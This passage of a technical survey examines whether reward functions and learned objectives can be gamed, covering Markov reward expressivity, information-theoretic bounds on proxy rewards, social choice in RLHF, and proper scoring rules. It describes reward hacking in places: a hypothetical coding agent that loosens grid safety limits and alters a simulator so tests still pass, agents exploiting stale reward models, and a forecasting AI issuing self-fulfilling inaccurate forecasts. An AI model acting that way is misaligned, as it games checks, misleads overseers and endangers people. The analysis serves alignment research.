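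So a reward function need not contain a loophole. But both constructions assume that the designer can already identify good behaviour. One requires knowing the right actions in every state, and the other requires a way to recognise every good history. Leike and colleagues call their example trivial and list what it leaves out: a learned reward model must have enough capacity to represent the function, learn it from a practical amount of feedback and generalise correctly, and the agent must end up close to optimal.

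### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A designer may want to convey more than a single best policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse; a ranking of policies; and a ranking of trajectories (fixed-length sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

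Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot might alternate between the attic and the kitchen, and either mop or dust in each. The owner wants it to mop one room and dust the other, and doesn't mind which, so the reward must make both plans optimal. The robot mops the attic under one plan and dusts it under the other, so both actions must be optimal there, and the same holds in the kitchen. But then a robot that mops both rooms takes an optimal action at every step, so its plan is optimal too. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, so it cannot make the value of mopping the kitchen depend on what happened in the attic.

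For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If going north and going east are both optimal everywhere, so is a zigzag between them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows more generally that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of all policies that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. So no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because a list that permits all three actions also permits always playing rock.

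Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of these sets. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

But a task can be inexpressible without being gameable. The owner who would accept either cleaning plan loses nothing by rewarding just one, say mopping the attic and dusting the kitchen. The limit matters more when the designer needs the whole ranking, for example when training may stop early.

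### Adding memory or more rewards

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the past. If the robot's state includes a record of what it did in the attic, the designer can reward it for doing the other job in the kitchen. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple construction of the state can resolve this kind of counterexample. The reward proposed by Leike and colleagues depends on the whole history, so the theorem about Markov rewards does not contradict their proposal. The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows quickly. A robot with two options at each step has over a billion after 30 steps.

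*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) instead uses several rewards and sets a minimum for each. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot starts in the attic. One reward gives 1 for each mopping and the other gives −1, and their discounted totals must be at least 2 and −8 respectively. The discounted number of moppings is 0 for a robot that only dusts, 10 for one that only mops, and 4.7 and 5.3 for the two acceptable plans, so only those two meet both minimums.

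Miura proves that this method can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. The method needs at most as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, but that limit can be large, since even an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including temporal logic and rewards with a finite memory. They argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. The theorem of Abel and colleagues is therefore a limit on one notation for goals, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) also presents it that way.

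Abel and colleagues also show that a Markov reward may exist for a task in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward.

### Counting the bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information a designer must supply when the environment is unknown. In their model, an outcome is a whole course of events, and the true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The designer fixes a proxy reward without knowing the environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

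Both reward functions score only outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist*. They call an objective *deontological* if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

They measure performance against two baselines:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the expected true reward of the best policy that someone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, doing little good or harm.
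- The *primordial value*, V̄, comes from an agent that knows the environment but maximises a reward function chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. It is the expected true reward under the best such function. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

Marklund and colleagues consider cases where V̄ is far below V₀. They choose a safety threshold V† between the two and call any expected value below it catastrophic. A catastrophe in this sense is net harm relative to the best uninformed policy, and the harm is bounded because no outcome is worth less than −1.

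The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let σ̄ be the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward function. Theorem 1 states that if the proxy r̂ achieves an expected true value of at least V†, then

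$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right),$$

where

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy. It measures how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward, and any fixed-length message that conveys the proxy must be at least that many bits long. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what is attainable.

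This is among the strongest results for the claim that objectives are gameable. Its conclusion extends to net harm, and it covers every outcome-based proxy that contains too little information, whether hand-coded or trained on human feedback. But the result depends on its assumptions and concerns an average over possible true rewards and environments, so a particular designer might avoid that harm by luck.

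### Why the bits add up

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a toy problem. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, and that safe outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0. Each outcome also has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the agent can choose any attainable outcome.

We can imagine that each outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000,000. A random draw then picks one label, and the agent can bring about only the outcomes with that label.

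1. Whichever label comes up, the agent picks the outcome with that label that has the highest proxy score. The proxy therefore amounts to a list of a million picks, one for each label.
2. If the designer conveys nothing about the true reward, each pick is safe with probability 0.01.
3. To raise that probability to 0.5 for a single pick, the designer must convey at least D(0.5‖0.01) ≈ 2.33 bits.
4. Picks with different labels are different outcomes, and their rewards are independent. Information about one pick doesn't help with any other, so the total is at least 2.33 million bits.
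5. The designer cannot save bits by concentrating on some of the labels. Making half the picks certainly safe and leaving the rest to chance would take about 3.3 bits per label.

The designer must in effect write a contingency plan for a million situations, only one of which will arise.

The toy problem also shows how acting at random can beat optimising an arbitrary reward. Marklund and colleagues stipulate that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random attainable outcome. The theorem likewise assumes a gap between these two baselines and does not prove that one exists in the real world.

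### From kilobytes to terabytes

The bound of 2.33 million bits is about 291 kilobytes, smaller than a typical phone photo. The bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer or outcomes become harder to attain. In the table, the threshold V† is always 0.5, and the first column is the term V̄ + σ̄/2 from the theorem.

| Value of an arbitrary reward | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
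| 0.01 | One in a thousand | 291 bytes |
| 0.01 | One in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| One millionth | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| One trillionth | One in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

Lower attainability multiplies the number of bits required, while the value of an arbitrary reward affects it only logarithmically. For comparison, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the required bits in every row but the last. That capacity doesn't guarantee a faithful objective, because the bound is only a minimum and the model must also store the right bits.

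Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases lie far beyond this table. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and whose proxy objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch this flaw after discovering it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

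An outcome here is the full record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so they suggest that a contingency plan would need millions or billions of records. If each took terabytes, the plan would be too long to write down.

But the bound depends on how much information it takes to identify some safe outcome, and this estimate is based on how much it takes to specify one outcome exactly. If half of all outcomes were safe, identifying one would take about one bit, however long the records were. For the factor D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the value of an arbitrary reward would have to be about 1 divided by a number with 4.8 trillion digits. That is conceivable only if almost every detail of the record matters. If the utility doesn't depend on the exact timing of most log entries, for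 example, the estimate is much too high.

### When outcomes resemble one another

Low attainability might still make the required amount of information enormous, since an exact record of a year's events is almost impossible to reproduce. However, Theorem 1 treats the values of two records as unrelated even when the records differ in only one log entry, so an agent that learned that one blackout is bad would learn nothing about the next.

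Theorem 2 relaxes this by grouping the outcomes into known cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. The bound keeps its form, but *a* becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that the grouping barely helps in a deterministic environment, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

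That conclusion depends on the grouping. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The agent can then reach the cell in 63% of environments, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to under 4. Real cases presumably lie in between. A broad cell such as "the grid ran normally all year" may be reachable in most environments, even though each exact record of such a year is not.

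Independence between cells is also a strong assumption, because people's judgements about very different events often rest on the same reasons. Leike and colleagues suggest that a capable agent may already have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and that explaining an aligned reward in terms of those concepts could take much less effort than teaching it from scratch.

The theorem's assumption that the true reward is independent of what is attainable may also fail. Outcomes close to the present state of the world may be both safer and easier to reach than others. If so, even an arbitrary reward would lead to safe outcomes more often than it would under that assumption.

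### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

The bound does not apply to objectives that score actions. Using the construction of Skalse and colleagues, a designer could reward the agent for following the best uninformed policy and penalise every other action. The agent would then achieve the contemporary value V₀, which is at or above the safety threshold. This objective requires no bits of information about the true reward, because the uninformed policy by definition contains none.

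An outcome-based objective could copy this solution if outcomes reliably showed what the agent had done. The designer could reward any record in which the coding agent made no changes to the software. Specifying this reward takes no information about the environment or the true reward, so it would raise the primordial value to at least V₀ and close the gap the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore relevant only when outcomes don't reliably show what the agent did, for instance because it can falsify the logs.

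Scoring actions has its own drawback. With an outcome-based objective, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. An objective that rewards imitation can cover only what people already know how to do, and Marklund and colleagues think the promise of superintelligence depends on going beyond this.

### Weaker optimisation and later corrections

Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that exactly maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters, and that such systems do not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective once in use. Some people worry that these systems might still behave as if they were optimising one.

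Their Theorem 3, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents under weaker optimisation pressure. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximises λ times its proxy reward minus its KL divergence from that mixture, so a larger λ means more pressure. If there is some chance that these starting policies differ in true value, then for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero give the agent an expected true value above V₀.

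The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise. With a small enough η, the proxy contains almost no information. At zero pressure the agent's value is V₀, and as the pressure rises from zero, the value at first increases at a rate of

$$\eta \times \text{average variance in true value among the starting policies}.$$

This rate is positive, so a sufficiently gentle push helps.

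The gain may be tiny. If half the starting policies are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η = 0.01 the expected value initially rises by only 0.0001 per unit of λ. The theorem also shows only that some suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't cover the proxy a designer has, which might lower the expected value when optimized, and it gives no method for finding a safe λ. In practice, developers limit the pressure with KL penalties or early stopping.

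Marklund and colleagues also propose continually updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer can correct behaviour as it occurs, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn from the environment what the designer wants. Leike and colleagues recommend training the reward model alongside the agent. They cite early experiments in which agents learned to exploit reward models that no longer received feedback, since nobody could correct the loopholes the agents found.

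In the toy problem, a designer who has to prepare for every label must supply at least 2.33 million bits. A designer who can wait until the label is known has only one pick to improve, which takes at least 2.33 bits, but must be able to judge an outcome before the agent brings it about. Marklund and colleagues leave open the conditions under which continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

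## What do voting theorems prove about combining many people's values?

An AI system that serves many people needs an objective that combines their conflicting values. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has two famous impossibility theorems about combining values. Arrow's theorem concerns whether a group's ranking can be consistent. Only the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns gaming, and it covers gaming by voters rather than by the AI system.

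### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second C, A, B, and the third B, C, A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the conditions. There are at least three options, and a rule turns everyone's rankings into one collective ranking. The rule should satisfy four requirements:

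- *Unrestricted domain*: it works whatever rankings people hold.
- *Consistency*: the collective ranking compares every pair of options and has no cycles.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies all four. In a dictatorship, whenever one particular person prefers A to B, so does the group, whatever anyone else thinks.

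Arrow's theorem is about the consistency of a collective ranking. It involves no proxy, no optimiser and no true objective that an agent could lower, so it doesn't even establish misranking. If a group settles on a ranking by an imperfect rule, the theorem doesn't imply that an agent can exploit that ranking.

### Ways round the theorem

Designers can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to weaken the independence condition.

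| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The *Borda count* gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest victory in the majority cycle, A's over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A. The three rules choose different winners, but each produces a consistent ranking.

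Another way to avoid the impossibility is to restrict the preferences people can have. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as answers from very short to very long, and everyone has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. With these *single-peaked* preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) generalises Arrow's theorem and shows that the impossibility holds if and only if there is a cyclic structure among the possible preferences.

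The rules Arrow considered also use only rankings. If people can report how strongly they feel on a scale that means the same for everyone, the group can add up the numbers. In the three-person cycle, suppose the first person values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, the second at 2, 0 and 10, and the third at 0, 10 and 3. The totals are 12, 19 and 13, so B wins and there is no cycle. But it is hard to establish that one person's 10 equals another's.

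### Who games a vote

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule either is a dictatorship or lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking in at least one situation. A rule under which nobody can ever gain this way is called *strategyproof*.

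The Borda count is easy to manipulate. With four options, it gives 3 points to a voter's first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Two voters rank the options A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D.

| Third voter's report | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: B, A, C, D | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| False: B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The third voter makes B win by pretending to like A least. The voter's true and false rankings both place B above A, so no voter's order of A and B has changed, yet the group's order has. The Borda count satisfies Arrow's other conditions but violates independence, and the third voter exploits that violation.

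In this kind of gaming, people give false information to the rule that sets the objective. An AI system trained on the resulting objective could then optimise it perfectly without doing anything its designers would recognise as reward hacking. The theorem guarantees only that an opportunity for such gaming exists in some situation, not how often such opportunities arise or how much damage they do. In this example, the other two voters get their second choice. The third voter also needs some idea of how the others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues note that ignorance of others' votes can weaken the incentive to lie, though designers often cannot count on that ignorance.

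### Reward models count votes

Chatbot training methods amount to an election. Developers usually fit a single reward to everyone's comparisons of answers with the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for noisily rational choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ in ways that the model's inputs don't capture, the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that an answer beats another one. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

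Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to the reward r(y) of an answer y improves the predictions, which requires

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right],$$

where z is a randomly drawn answer. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

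The four-option election example therefore also applies to three annotators comparing four answers. The reward model scores A highest if the third annotator answers honestly, but B highest if that annotator pretends to like A least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have this incentive to misreport their preferences.

Honest feedback can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 20. Mentioning them is worth 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving them out, so training teaches the chatbot to omit them. If the true objective is average value, this is a net harm compared with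 a chatbot that mentions the grants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches average value if the differences between people act like the same random noise on every answer. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

The hidden difference can also lie in the instructions annotators receive. In one public dataset, annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of data and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks, compared with under 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible values for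 each answer and judged answers by its low end. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### Duplicates and unanimous preferences

Whoever chooses the answers to compare can also change the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, and we add a paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 40% against X and 100% against its paraphrase, an average of 70%. The reward model now scores Y highest, although nobody's opinion of X and Y has changed. Halpern and colleagues explain that such near-duplicates are common because language models produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a training method that provably limits the effect by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

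Real reward models cannot give every answer an independent score, which causes a further problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's known features, where training chooses only the weights. It proves that the Bradley–Terry method, and a broad class of others that minimise a convex loss, can violate unanimity. The learned reward can rank answer A above answer B even though every annotator prefers B. This happens because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and a better fit on other pairs can outweigh a worse fit on this one.

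This result establishes misranking for any true objective that respects unanimous preferences. It shows that such cases exist for some features and some populations, not that they are common. The same methods can also fail when the majority preferences form a ranking that a weighted sum could express, by returning a different ranking. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that avoids both failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that reduces both failures compared with Bradley–Terry but doesn't eliminate them. Halpern and colleagues report that other researchers have shown that unanimity can also fail with richer reward models.

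### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value a training method can lose by relying on comparisons. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method could lose half the value available.

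If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

where a larger β means more decisive choices. Standard training without a KL penalty has a distortion of at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
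|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The problem gets worse when people choose more decisively, because their choices show which answer they prefer but hardly show by how much. For example, suppose that β = 5 and that about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, but the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time. If the minority's share is exactly right, every pair of answers splits the vote evenly, so no one can tell from the data which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

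Distortion measures shortfall as the ratio of the best achievable value to the value achieved. Gölz and colleagues prove that when a KL limit keeps the model close to its starting policy, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the pairs to compare in certain correlated ways, distortion has no upper limit. Even then, nobody can lose more than 1, since every value lies between 0 and 1. The ratio can become huge only because the achieved value is close to zero.

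A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the lowest distortion in the table, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. In the three-person cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time, so the method doesn't have to reduce the group's preferences to a single ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the method matches an old voting rule, maximal lotteries.

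Developers can also collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population.

### Rules that resist misreporting, and their price

Gölz and colleagues assume that people answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, and one of its examples shows how an annotator can gain by lying. We can picture it as two annotators, one who values only brevity and one who values only detail. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, while a terse one scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both annotators are honest, the balanced answer has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity,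 the balanced answer's apparent total falls to 0.5, so the system chooses the terse one. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the second's falls from 0.5 to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

Under an existing method that adds up people's rewards, a single strategic annotator can provably destroy almost all the achievable value in the worst case. Strategyproof methods also lose value, achieving at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case with k annotators. The proof of this limit uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method may follow one annotator, whose favourite may be useless to everyone else, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be worthless.

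*Random dictatorship* picks a person by lottery and chooses the option they rank first. Lying is pointless, because a person's ranking matters only if they are drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, this is the only strategyproof rule based on rankings that treats everyone alike and never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. However, it ignores compromises. Suppose each of ten people has a favourite worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. Random dictatorship gives an average value of 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.9.

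When preferences are single-peaked, the group can use the median report. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer from 0 to 10, each of whom wants the final rating to be close to their own view. One thinks the answer deserves 3, and the other two think it deserves 6. If the group takes the average, the first person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 whatever the first person reports, so that person gains nothing by lying.

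The median ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the median user loses 1 unit when the grants are mentioned, so choosing by the median leaves them out, even though mentioning them gives a higher average. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of each feature across the annotators' learned rewards. They prove that annotators can gain less by lying as each provides more data, and that the result approaches the best average reward as the number of annotators also grows. The proof assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, which it could not do with only the terse and balanced answers. It also assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group, which doesn't happen when opinions are as lopsided as those about the grants.

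*Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payments take into account how strongly people feel. People report what each option is worth to them in money, the rule picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays the amount that the others lose because that person takes part. In the example with two annotators, the first pays nothing if they are honest, because the second gets their favourite answer anyway. If the first lies, the terse answer wins and the second loses 0.5, so the first must pay 0.5. This leaves the first with 0.25, compared with 0.5 for being honest. In general, a person's value minus their payment equals the group's total minus an amount they cannot influence, so they do best when the rule maximises the true total.

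VCG payments need no later check against the facts, unlike proper scoring rules, which reward accurate forecasts. But they require people to pay, and they measure value by willingness to pay, which gives richer people more influence. Groups can also gain by lying together. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several adaptations of VCG to chatbot training but think payments are often impractical.

### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

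Some writers treat these theorems as limits on alignment. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites Arrow's theorem together with impossibility theorems about the ethics of population size. Like Arrow's theorem, the population theorems show that a set of attractive principles is inconsistent. They do not show that an optimiser will exploit an objective that satisfies most of those principles.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) makes two claims about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first, based on Arrow's theorem, is that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. No non-dictatorial rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, and reasonable rules disagree, so Mishra's proposal that developers disclose which rule they use is sensible. But having to choose among several imperfect rules does not make alignment impossible. Under the assumptions of Siththaranjan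 and colleagues, standard training produces a consistent, non-dictatorial ranking that respects unanimity and violates only Arrow's independence condition.

Mishra's stronger claim, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", relies on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can handle all possible preferences, respect unanimity and also let each of two people decide one choice that is purely their own business. Mishra illustrates this with three statements about a political party. Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both prefer statement 3 to statement 1, and Mishra lets B decide between 2 and 3. This gives the ranking 2, 3, 1, which is consistent and respects unanimity, so the example contains no conflict. It would contain one if B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3, A decided between 1 and 3, and B decided between 2 and 3. Statement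 3 would then rank above 1 by A's choice, 1 above 2 by unanimity, and 2 above 3 by B's choice, so no consistent ranking would be possible.

Sen's theorem shows that, for some sets of preferences, letting people decide their own private matters conflicts with following unanimous preferences. This doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that a democratically trained system will always violate some private preference of its users. A designer can let each user decide their own private matters and accept that the outcome will sometimes go against a unanimous preference.

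Conitzer and colleagues mention Mishra's paper only in a footnote, but they answer the general worry that diverse feedback will make a system behave erratically. They agree that naively combining judgements can produce inconsistent results. Suppose a chatbot should give an answer exactly when it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks an answer is safe but unhelpful, a second thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Two of the three find the answer safe and two find it helpful, but two oppose giving it. A common remedy is to consider only consistent sets of judgements and pick the one closest to what the evaluators reported. Here, each evaluator's own judgements are equally close, so the developer still needs a tie-breaking rule, such as withholding the answer when in doubt.

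## Which objectives provably make the intended behaviour the best strategy?

Designers can write down the true objective in full for a few narrow kinds of task, such as forecasting an event, proving a theorem or copying a demonstrator. This guarantees that no optimiser, however strong, can game the objective, but only if the agent cannot influence the standard used to judge it.

Potential shaping and the safe proxies for finite policy sets also rule out some kinds of gaming, but both start from the true reward. *Proper scoring rules* work without it and, like VCG payments, make honesty the best strategy, here for people or AI systems that make forecasts.

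### Honest forecasts

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p of rain. The *Brier penalty* is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is q, the average penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. When the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

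A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Some natural rules are not proper. For example, if the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 can raise its expected score from 0.58 to 0.70 by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

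Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that all proper rules share one geometry. For two outcomes, plot the expected score of an honest forecaster against the true chance q. The result is a curve G that never bends downwards. A forecaster who reports p instead gets the height, at q, of a straight line that touches the curve at p:

$$S(p,q) = G(p) + G'(p)\,(q-p).$$

Such a line never rises above the curve, so lying never gives a higher expected score than honesty. If we count the Brier penalty as a negative score, the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q).

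### Forecasts that change the event

The proof assumes that q stays fixed while the forecaster chooses p. This assumption fails when people act on the forecast in ways that change q. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence the event they are about.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance if the forecaster announces 50%, and is certain if the forecaster announces 100%. Both forecasts are *self-fulfilling*, meaning that announcing them makes them accurate. The average Brier penalty is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second, so the forecaster prefers to make the event certain.

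In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper gives a formula for how the chance of a run depends on the forecast, and we can use it to work out the penalties.

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance after readers see it | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
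| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The highest-scoring report is 100%, which is inaccurate and makes a run very likely. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate and would probably have saved the bank. If the designer cares about the bank as well as accuracy, maximising the score is worse overall than forecasting 10%.

A forecaster can do better by being dishonest even when only one forecast is self-fulfilling. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.7 if the forecast is 0.7, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance by a quarter of a percentage point. If the forecaster reports 0.8, the chance becomes 0.725 and the average penalty is 0.205, slightly less than the 0.21 for the accurate report.

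Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in this way in some environment. They also prove that if the forecast's influence is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and accurate.

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. If f(p) is the chance of the event after a report of p, a little calculus shows that a best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

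$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The first factor on the right is how strongly the forecast moves the event, and the second is the slope of the scoring curve divided by its curvature. For the Brier rule, that ratio is p − ½. In the example, the ratio is 0.3, and a quarter of that is 0.075, the gap between 0.8 and 0.725.

Oesterheld and colleagues randomly generated simulated environments with five possible outcomes and found the report with the best expected Brier score in each. Across 948 environments, that report was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were toy environments, so the figure doesn't estimate how far off a real forecaster would be.

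### Repairs for self-fulfilling forecasts

For two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve G whose curvature is large relative to its slope. With G(p) = e^{Kp}, the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K at every p. In the example, K = 25 keeps the error to 0.01.

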